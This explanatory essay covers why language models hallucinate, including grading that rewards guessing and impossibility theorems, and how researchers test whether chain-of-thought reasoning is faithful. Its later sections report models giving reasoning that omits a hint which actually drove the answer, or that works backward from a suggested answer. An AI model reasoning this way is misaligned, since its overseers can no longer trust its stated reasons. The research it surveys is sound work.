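- the documents are independent samples from a world that does not change, and each contains at most one arbitrary fact and no falsehoods;
- plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts;
- given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and equally frequent on average;
- the model generates text without a prompt.

The assumption about unseen statements is the most demanding. *Innovation* (2026) shows that if unseen facts can differ in frequency, the bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough. Kalai and Vempala had already given a weaker bound for this case, but it is useful only if falsehoods outnumber facts by much more than the number of training documents. In the experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that effect sizes varied widely between models and datasets, so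 they relied only on the general relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and miscalibration.

The bound also does not explain some of the best-known hallucinations. Models have often invented books and articles, but most real publications appear in many places, such as library catalogues and authors' websites. For facts like these, M is close to zero, so the bound requires no hallucination.

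In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to prompts and to training text that includes "I don't know". They also showed that a calibrated model must generate errors if it would often misclassify statements as valid or invalid. This covers mistakes that don't come from gaps in the training text. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", because it receives tokens such as "SEE" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought, spelled the word out and counted one.

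Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala deny that hallucination is inevitable, though others have offered proofs that it is for any computable model. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it predicts text poorly and so isn't calibrated in their sense. Calibration in this sense differs from calibration of stated confidence. A base model might generate a false report about someone's lunch because such reports are common, and then correctly give it a low P(True).

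### Why guessing pays on most tests

Post-training is supposed to remove these inventions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that it often fails because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guidelines an abstention could still score lower than a fair answer containing an invention.

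Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention earns zero. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model therefore gains by answering only if its confidence is above the threshold. The table gives the expected score for three levels of confidence.

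| Chance of being right | t = 0, no penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer reverses the ranking of OpenAI's two small models. On the SimpleQA figures above, o4-mini scores 0.24 − 0.75 = −0.51, and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 0.22 − 0.26 = −0.04. Some developers already report this kind of score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests, includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

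One objection is that public tests are not the only source of the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human preferences rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct, which would continue even if every public test changed its scoring. Developers can also penalise errors in their own training. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of SimpleQA, which lowered its accuracy somewhat, so developers can resist the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues could reply that a model with fewer hallucinations still looks worse on most rankings, which discourages developers from adopting the methods that produced it.

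### What happened when the rule was tried

To test the remedy, Kalai and colleagues applied a check for hallucination to the four models in the SimpleQA comparison. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The check is a crude version of the idea behind semantic entropy. The table compares results with and without it. The last column shows the average score when the question stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1.

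| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and more than two-thirds of the wrong answers and improved every score under the stated rule. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Stating the rule helped even without the check. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02, when the researchers applied the penalty without mentioning it, to 0.22 when the question stated the rule.

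However, the penalty itself accounts for much of this result, since the check also improved all four scores when the researchers subtracted a point for each error without telling the models. Stating the rule matters more when a test covers several thresholds, because a model cannot adjust to a penalty that isn't stated. Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helped when the question stated that there was no penalty, but they used a different procedure there, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

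The models did not adjust well to high penalties. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four had negative average scores without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A model that knew its own chances of being right and followed the scoring rule would have averaged at least zero, but the rule does not provide that knowledge.

The experiment shows which methods the rule would favour, but not whether training with it would reduce hallucination, because nobody trained a model on the new scores. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. The model therefore usually has to work out from the question how cautious to be. Someone who asks for the weight limit of a lift needs a more cautious answer than someone who asks what an acronym stands for.

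## What logic and learning theory rule out

Better training and testing can make a language model more accurate and more likely to abstain. But mathematicians have proved that no program can do certain tasks, and some writers conclude from these proofs that hallucination or unsafe behaviour can never be eliminated. Each proof rests on assumptions, and its conclusion may not hold for a system that does not meet them.

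### Knowing everything that follows

The standard logic of knowledge, which goes back to Hintikka, starts with the possible worlds that are consistent with what a person knows. She knows a proposition if it is true in all of them. This makes her logically omniscient. If she knows p, and q is true in every world where p is, then q is true in all her worlds, so she knows q too. She also knows every mathematical truth, because those hold in all worlds, so on this account a child who has just learned to multiply would know that 8,051 is 83 × 97.

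Probability theory has the same problem, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A consequence must be at least as probable as any statement it follows from, so an ideal reasoner would be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

No real reasoner is like this, so the proof shows a fault in the model of knowledge, not a limit on reasoners. The model assumes that every world a person considers possible obeys the laws of logic, and that she knows whatever is true in all those worlds. Awareness logic, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern developed in the 1980s, drops the second assumption. It adds a list of propositions the person is aware of, and she explicitly knows only the listed propositions that are true in all her worlds.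 Another repair drops the first assumption and allows impossible worlds, such as one in which 8,051 is prime.

*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four ways to model agents who don't know everything that follows from what they know, including awareness logic and impossible worlds. It recommends choosing among them according to why the knowledge is missing. Awareness logic suits a student who has never thought about the factors of 8,051, while impossible worlds suit one who has miscalculated and thinks it might be prime. Neither approach determines how confident a student should be that 8,051 is prime before she has done the calculation.

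In logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

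Suppose a reasoner kept offering to buy or sell shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents, for larger and larger n, where each share pays $1 if the claim is true. A trader could sell it these shares and pay out about 10 cents each on average, since about one digit in ten is a 7. To stop the trader from gaining about 40 cents a share indefinitely, the reasoner has to lower its price to about 10 cents, which it can do long before anyone calculates the digits.

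Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders and sets prices at which the traders' combined strategy can gain almost nothing. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. The result shows that a reasoner can handle logical uncertainty in a principled way without being omniscient, though not that any language model does so.

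### Löb's theorem and self-trust

A reasoning system would be easier to rely on if it could prove that everything it proves is true. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out for a large class of systems. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers. Using Kurt Gödel's method of coding statements and proofs as numbers, the system can express claims about its own proofs. If □A means "the system proves A", then □A → A means that A is true if the system proves it. According to the theorem, the system can prove □A → A only if it can prove A.

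The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives in full, uses three facts about provability:

- If the system proves A, it also proves □A.
- The system proves that if A → B and A are both provable, then B is provable.
- The system proves □A → □□A.

It also uses Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences, which gives a sentence B that the system proves equivalent to □B → A ("if this sentence is provable, then A"). Now suppose that the system proves □A → A.

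1. The system proves that B implies □B → A. By the first two facts, it also proves that if B is provable, then □B → A is provable.
2. By the third fact, if B is provable, then □B is provable as well. Combining this with step 1, the system proves □B → □A.
3. The supposition was □A → A, so the system proves □B → A.
4. This is equivalent to B, so the system proves B.
5. The system therefore proves □B, and from step 3 it proves A.

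If the system could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem it would then prove the falsehood 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own soundness. It cannot even prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

This limits an agent that acts only on proofs. Suppose it wants to build a more capable successor that uses the same axioms and takes an action only after proving it harmless. The agent would like to conclude that any action the successor takes will be harmless, because the successor will have proved it so. That inference has the form □A → A, and the agent can make it only where it has already proved A itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that this holds even if the agent knows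 that the other agent reasons correctly within the same system. The agent cannot trust itself in this way either. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. The agent could give its successor weaker axioms, whose soundness it can prove, but then each generation would need weaker axioms than the last.

The theorem assumes a consistent system with a fixed set of axioms that a computer can list and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. It also assumes that trust requires formal proof. It gives no reason to doubt that the system is sound. Mathematicians can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent by using stronger axioms, though the stronger axioms cannot prove their own consistency. A system's proof of its own soundness would also be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove anything.

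One way around the obstacle is to check each change instead of trusting the successor in general. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that a program be allowed to modify itself only if the modification comes with a proof. An engineer can then establish properties of the whole system, but still has to trust the logic the proofs are written in.

Another option is to ask for less than proof. Logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that they avoid paradox because they can access those future beliefs only with limited precision. A language model that outputs "my answers are reliable" has not proved anything, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it. Whether to believe the claim depends on other evidence, such as the model's record.

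### The knower paradox

David Kaplan and Richard Montague found a related problem for knowledge in 1960. They were studying the puzzle of the surprise examination, in which a teacher announces a test on a day that the students cannot know beforehand. Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, describes their paradox as a purified form of that puzzle. Here is a simple version:

S: Mara does not know S.

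It needs three principles about Mara. Whatever she knows is true. She knows that this is so. And if she correctly deduces something from what she knows, she knows that too. They lead to a contradiction:

1. Suppose Mara knows S. Then S is true, which means that she doesn't know it. The supposition contradicts itself, so Mara does not know S.
2. This is exactly what S states, so S is true.
3. The argument so far used only logic, the wording of S and the principle that whatever Mara knows is true. Mara knows all of these. If she works through the argument, she deduces S from what she knows, and therefore knows S.
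4. But step 1 established that she does not.

If Mara never thinks about S, her friend can accept the first two steps and know that S is true. The contradiction arises only when Mara does the reasoning herself, and it would arise in the same way if she were a machine.

Each principle looks harmless, but we have to reject at least one unless the language forbids sentences like S. Someone who rejects closure, as Dretske did, can deny that the deduction gives Mara knowledge. But his zebra example gives no reason to deny it here. In that example, the observer can't rule out that the animal is a painted mule, whereas Mara has no such possibility to rule out and has worked through a short, valid proof.

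Many logicians instead represent knowledge as an operator rather than a predicate. A predicate such as "Mara knows" applies to the name of a sentence, and names allow a sentence to refer to itself. An operator such as "not" attaches directly to a sentence, without naming it. Grim (1993), in *Operators in the paradox of the knower*, reports the prevailing view that knowledge must be an operator. But this change helps only if nothing else in the language allows self-reference. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard operator logics become inconsistent once they allow reflective sentences. These include the usual logic of belief, which allows beliefs to be false but has every believer believe that her own beliefs are true. That is enough for Löb's theorem to apply. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the contradiction.

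Grim takes the paradox to be an argument against omniscience, or knowing all truths. The argument is compatible with Mara or a language model knowing ordinary facts, such as that Vienna is the capital of Austria.

### What Rice's theorem allows

An auditor cannot have a procedure that correctly determines, for every program, whether it will ever do something harmful. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no such procedure exists for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

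The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program X and input w, whether X eventually stops when run on w. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general argument. As an example, suppose someone had a detector for programs that output "Vienna" on at least one input. For any X and w, she could write a new program that ignores its own input, runs X on w, and then outputs "Vienna". The new program outputs "Vienna" if and only if X stops on w, so she could use the detector to find out whether X stops, without running the new program. This would contradict Turing's result, so the detector cannot exist.

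*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies the same reasoning to a verifier that determines whether any given AI model's outputs are acceptable for every input. It also describes an adversarial model built to fool any proposed verifier. A program can do this by running the verifier on its own code and doing the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

The theorem assumes that the programs have unlimited time and memory, and that the procedure must always give a correct answer. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem does not make every particular case undecidable. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "Graz" plainly never prints "Vienna". A verifier may also answer "don't know", and engineers can write programs to be easier to verify. Machine-checked proofs of particular programs rely on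 this freedom.

A language model on its own always stops, because it does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token and its software limits the length of prompts and answers. If the software always picks the most probable token, an auditor could in principle find out whether the model ever outputs "Vienna" by trying every prompt. Rice's theorem, which is about arbitrary programs, doesn't rule out this check. But nobody could carry it out in practice, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens. An assistant that can write and run programs of any length comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions.

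### Why data never select a hypothesis

Learning raises a different difficulty, because a learner has to go beyond the cases it has seen. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before 2030. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined in 2030 or later will be blue.

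Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on the words we start from. Let "bleen" mean blue if first examined before 2030, and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green": grue if first examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen. Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have often used in successful predictions, which bases the choice on our past practice rather than on anything we observe about emeralds.

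The no-free-lunch theorems state this point mathematically. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, summarises them as showing that no learner is better than another without some assumption about the cases it will meet. A small example illustrates the idea of the proof. Two learners have seen the same training data and must each answer two new yes-or-no questions. The table shows how many each learner gets right for every possible pair of true answers.

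| True answers | Learner A answers yes, yes | Learner B answers no, yes |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 0 |
| no, yes | 1 | 2 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If all four pairs are equally likely, both learners will get half of the answers right on average, as would any other learner, regardless of what they learned from the training data.

The result depends on every pattern being equally likely, but in the world some patterns are much more common than others. A learner that prefers smooth or simple patterns can therefore do much better than chance. The theorem shows that this preference cannot come from the data alone. It has to come from the learner's design, or from earlier experience that itself needed a preference to interpret. In the case of the diamond in the vault, for example, the data alone cannot settle the choice between the direct translator and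 the human simulator.

### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argued that no language model can be free of hallucination. They defined a formal world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, and counted a model as hallucinating if it gives at least one wrong answer at every stage of its training. Their theorem is that for any list of models a computer can generate, there is a world with computable answers in which all the models hallucinate.

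The proof uses the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. Here it is with three models that answer with numbers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 6 |

In a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, we choose correct answers that differ from those on the diagonal, where Model 1 answers Question 1, Model 2 answers Question 2, and so on. For example, if Model 1 answers 4 to Question 1, we let the correct answer be 5. Every model therefore gets at least one answer wrong. The full proof lists every training stage of every model as a separate row. A stronger version chooses a correct answer to each question that differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point. Model 3 is then wrong on Question 3 and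 every question after it, so it makes infinitely many errors.

However, the proof shows only that for every model there is some world in which it fails, not that every model fails in the real world. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli extend the result to the real world on the grounds that the formal world is part of it. This works only if a model has to solve every computable problem that anyone could pose. They also give examples of real problems that are too hard for models with limited time, such as listing all strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, a list with over a million entries when n is 20. They accept that their theorem does not cover models that get information from outside sources such as databases.

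Bowen Xu objects that many questions have several good answers, and that "I don't know" should not count as an error. He also points out that prompts have limited length, so there are only finitely many and a model could in principle memorise them all, though with 10¹⁰⁰ short prompts this has no practical value. Another objection is that infinitely many errors can still be rare. A model that is wrong only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but only six in the first million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that enough good data and a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. This assumes that users' questions resemble the training data.

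Bowen Xu rejects that assumption and therefore still thinks hallucination is inevitable. The world changes, so a learner that generalises from the past will sometimes be wrong, like Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects to be fed every morning until the day the farmer kills it. A second model trained to detect the errors would face the same problem, because it also has to generalise. This argument shows that nothing guarantees a learner's predictions, which is weaker than showing that it must state falsehoods, because a learner can expect something without being certain of it.

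### What abstention can and cannot avoid

A system that is allowed to abstain can avoid hallucination entirely. For example, a program can look up answers in a database and output "I don't know" when it finds none. Kalai and colleagues add a calculator to such a program, so that it can correctly answer an unlimited number of questions, not only those whose answers it has stored. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli had argued earlier that a model that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world. For the program with a calculator, this would have to be a world where arithmetic is different, such as one where 3 + 8 is not 11.

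*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers a system that always stops and outputs "yes", "no" or "abstain" when asked whether a statement of arithmetic is true. No such system can answer "yes" to everything Peano arithmetic proves and "no" to everything it refutes, and abstain only on the rest. If it never answers wrongly, it must therefore abstain on some statements that Peano arithmetic proves or refutes.

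The proof uses Gödel's method to construct a sentence G equivalent to "the system does not answer yes to G". If the system answers "yes", Peano arithmetic can prove that it does and so refute G, which means the answer should have been "no". If the system answers "no" or abstains, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does not answer "yes" and so prove G, which means the answer should have been "yes". Either way, anyone could find the correct answer by running the system, but the system itself fails to give it.

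The proof assumes that the system always stops. A program that searches through all proofs will eventually settle every statement that Peano arithmetic proves or refutes, but it will run forever on the others. The limit also disappears in simpler areas of mathematics, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. A program can settle every statement there, although Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli note that the time needed can grow faster than exponentially. Imamura says his theorem gives no estimate of how often real systems hallucinate.

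### Which limits people share

The limits on learning apply to people as much as to machines. A person who has seen only green emeralds has no more evidence against "grue" than a neural network trained on the same observations. People may have better preferences among hypotheses, shaped by evolution and experience, and they can run experiments to tell some hypotheses apart. An AI system that can run experiments can do the same. The knower paradox applies to any person or machine that satisfies its three principles.

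Rice's theorem and Imamura's result apply to any procedure that someone could carry out step by step, including one that a person follows with pencil and paper. They limit all human thought only if a computer could do everything the mind does. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose have used Gödel's work to argue that it could not, because a mathematician can see the truth of a sentence that a given system cannot prove. The usual reply is that she can see this only if she knows that the system is consistent. A machine can also prove that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and it is in no worse a position than she is to establish that consistency.

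Löb's theorem is narrower, because it applies to reasoners whose conclusions are exactly what follows from a fixed and consistent set of axioms. A theorem-proving program can be such a reasoner, but people and language models are not, because their conclusions change and contradict each other. The theorem doesn't apply to them, but only because they lack the consistency that would make their proofs trustworthy.

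None of these limits explains the most familiar hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, wrongly attributed a famous paper to Andrej Karpathy. Finding the real author involved no undecidable problem or adversarial world, since a simple program could have looked up the paper in a catalogue.

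## Whether stated reasons are the reasons that produced the answer

None of these theorems stops a language model from giving a correct answer along with a good argument that had no influence on it.

The same thing happens with people. Suppose Tom, who hires drivers, rejects an applicant who lacks the required licence. The missing licence is a good reason to think her unsuitable, but Tom decided she was unsuitable as soon as he heard her accent, and would have done so whatever licence she held. If she asks why he rejected her, he can truthfully say that she lacks the licence, even though he based his belief on her accent.

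Many philosophers give a causal account of this basing relation, on which a reason is the basis of a belief if it produces or sustains the belief in the right way. Keith Lehrer objected with the example of a lawyer who becomes certain, from tarot cards, that his client is innocent. The cards prompt him to recheck the evidence, and he finds a complicated but sound proof. Only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced, yet Lehrer held that he knows his client is innocent because he understands the proof. Defenders of the causal account deny this. An auditor of an AI system doesn't need to settle the dispute, because she wants to know what would change the system's answer, and she can't learn that from a proof that has no effect on it.

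### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg drew a similar distinction between plausible and faithful explanations for language-processing systems. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a faithful explanation as one that matches the model's true reasoning process. Readers can judge plausibility from the text, but faithfulness depends on what happened inside the network. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore warns that human judgements of faithfulness may be unsound even when they seem natural. MYCIN's explanations avoided this problem because the program translated them from the rules it had run.

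Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Take a model that works out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. Its text derives a long side of 13 cm, adds the three sides and gives 30 cm. The conditions are:

- causal relevance: changing a step, such as the length of the long side, would change the answer;
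- causal dependence: the answer comes from these steps and not from something else, such as an answer that someone slipped into the prompt;
- completeness: the text includes every factor that was critical to the answer;
- soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning.

A chain of thought can meet these conditions without describing every multiplication in the network, just as a driver can explain a turn without mentioning her muscles. Soundness is an odd condition to include, since a faithful explanation can describe bad reasoning, and Barez and colleagues themselves say that it is not a strict requirement.

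Researchers often assume that chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues estimated that 217 of 1,000 papers using chains of thought rely on the text as an account of how the model works. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts.

### People misreport their reasons too

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) collected experiments in which people gave wrong accounts of what had influenced them. In one, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but about 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, the shoppers described the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone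 denied it had made any difference. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an onlooker would, by working out a plausible cause.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an effect they called choice blindness. They showed volunteers two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. The volunteers noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

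Both experiments involved slight preferences, so they don't show that people are usually wrong about why they chose a career or a house. The shoppers in the stocking experiment may also have been partly right about their reasons. If the last pair a shopper examined seemed to have the finest knit, the knit was a true reason for her choice, and she missed only what made it seem so fine. The same ambiguity arises when a language model's text leaves out something that influenced the answer.

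### How a hint test works

Researchers can run a version of the stocking experiment on a language model. They ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to an option the model did not choose, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". Here are invented results for 200 questions with four options each.

| Outcome when the hint is present | Questions |
|---|---|
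| The model keeps its original answer | 128 |
| It switches to the hinted option | 60 |
| It switches to one of the other two options | 12 |
| It switches to the hinted option, and its reasoning gives the hint as a reason | 18 of the 60 |

Models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. The two options that the hint did not suggest received 12 switches, or 6 each. If about 6 would also have gone to the hinted option without the hint, the hint caused about 54 of the 60 switches to that option. The reasoning mentions the hint in 18 cases, which is 30% of the 60 and 33% of the 54. In the other 42, it gives a different argument for the hinted option, and a reader who trusted that argument would wrongly expect the same answer without the hint.

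Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) made tests of this kind well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They suggested answers to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, or always put the right option in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, such biases lowered accuracy by up to 36% on a suite of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

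The essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains the logic of this design. It compares similar cases in which the bias changes the answer but no chain of thought mentions the bias, so the written reasoning is roughly constant. If the question affected the answer only through the text, the answers should not differ. The match is only rough, because the text argued for a different option when the answer changed. The bias may have influenced the written argument, as position may have influenced the shoppers' view of the knit.

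In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer models, which write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and an answer obtained unethically. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

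Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning did not match the computation that produced its answer. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model's output gave a cosine as 0.8 and derived 4 from it. Internally, the model had worked backward from the suggested answer to 0.8, because that value leads to 4.

### Replications with newer models

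Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models with published weights on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared two more models on hard science questions and used four other language models to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The table shows some results from both papers alongside those of Chen and colleagues.

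| Study | Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |
| Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 54.3% |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 89.4% |

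The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 differ by nearly 36 points, although both studies used the same types of hint. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the higher 2026 figures don't establish that models have improved. Within Young's results, training method and developer predicted the rate better than model size did.

Acknowledgement rates also varied with the kind of hint. In Young's tests, the reasoning acknowledged a user's opinion 53.9% of the time, but an appeal to consistency only 35.5%. Young also describes an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds more widely, someone reading a model's reasoning would usually learn that a hint had led to a wrong answer, but not that a correct answer had depended on one.

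A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only about 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they show the user. But final answers may omit the hint simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever its content. A keyword search can also count text that mentions a hint without treating it as a reason.

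*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models trained to reason at length do better than ordinary ones. With the hint about a Stanford professor, QwQ 32B scored 81.7% and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9%. The paper also looks for unfaithfulness in the 67% to 76% of cases where the model kept its correct answer, and finds that the text often omits the hint there too. Those omissions are much weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because an accurate account of the reasoning need not mention a hint that had no effect.

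The test no longer works for some models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used such clues much less often than its predecessors, and in some settings hardly at all. This makes the model harder to mislead, but it leaves researchers with few changed answers from which to calculate a rate.

### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting errors

A hint test checks for influences on the answer that the chain of thought leaves out. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) instead altered the chain of thought in four ways to test whether it affects the answer. The triangle problem shows what each alteration can reveal.

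| Test | Alteration | What a result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Stop the model after it states the lengths of the short sides, and make it answer | If it already gives 30 cm, it did not need the later steps |
| Adding a mistake | Change the long side from 13 cm to 16 cm, and let the model continue | An answer of 33 cm means it used that step; 30 cm means it did not |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the early steps and let the model continue | A different answer suggests that the exact wording carried information |
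| Filler | Replace the reasoning with dots | If the answer survives, the content of the reasoning was not needed |

Lanham and colleagues found that the reasoning affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others. On most tasks, it had less effect in larger models.

Sometimes a model makes the mistake itself. Barez and colleagues describe a kind of response, documented by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, in which the text gives the long side as 16 cm and then, without comment, adds 13 cm to the other sides. The answer is right but doesn't follow from the written steps, so some computation outside the text must have supplied the correct length.

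*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) identifies a problem with the test that inserts mistakes. Suppose a researcher changes 13 to 16 in a finished chain but leaves the last line, which still reads "the perimeter is 30 cm". A model that answers 30 may have copied the last line. In the paper's experiments, models given a finished chain tended to copy the stated answer without retracing the steps. But the steps mattered when small Qwen models wrote their own reasoning on school mathematics problems. These models were right 14% of the time when made to answer after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the whole chain. Lanham and colleagues avoided much of the copying problem by having the model rewrite everything after the inserted mistake.

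In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) applied an early-answering test to more capable models, using 100 school mathematics problems. A response counted as faithful if the model gave a different answer when told to answer without reasoning. By this measure, GPT-5.2 scored 54%, DeepSeek V3.2 44%, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Flash 26%.

These scores are a poor measure of faithfulness. A pupil who knows that 6 × 7 is 42 and also writes out a correct derivation would score zero. The scores are also unstable. Claude's rose from 27% to 89% when Mehta collected five responses to each problem instead of one. This suggests a fault in the measurement, because each response came from the same procedure and its chance of counting as faithful should not have changed.

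### Faithfulness as a flow of information

Altering a chain of thought shows whether it affects the answer, but not whether anything is missing from it. Jia and colleagues propose a definition that covers both. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. If the reasoning is faithful, everything in the prompt that matters to the answer reaches it through the chain of thought, along the path P → C → A. If it is unfaithful, some information takes a direct path from P to A. The definition has three parts:

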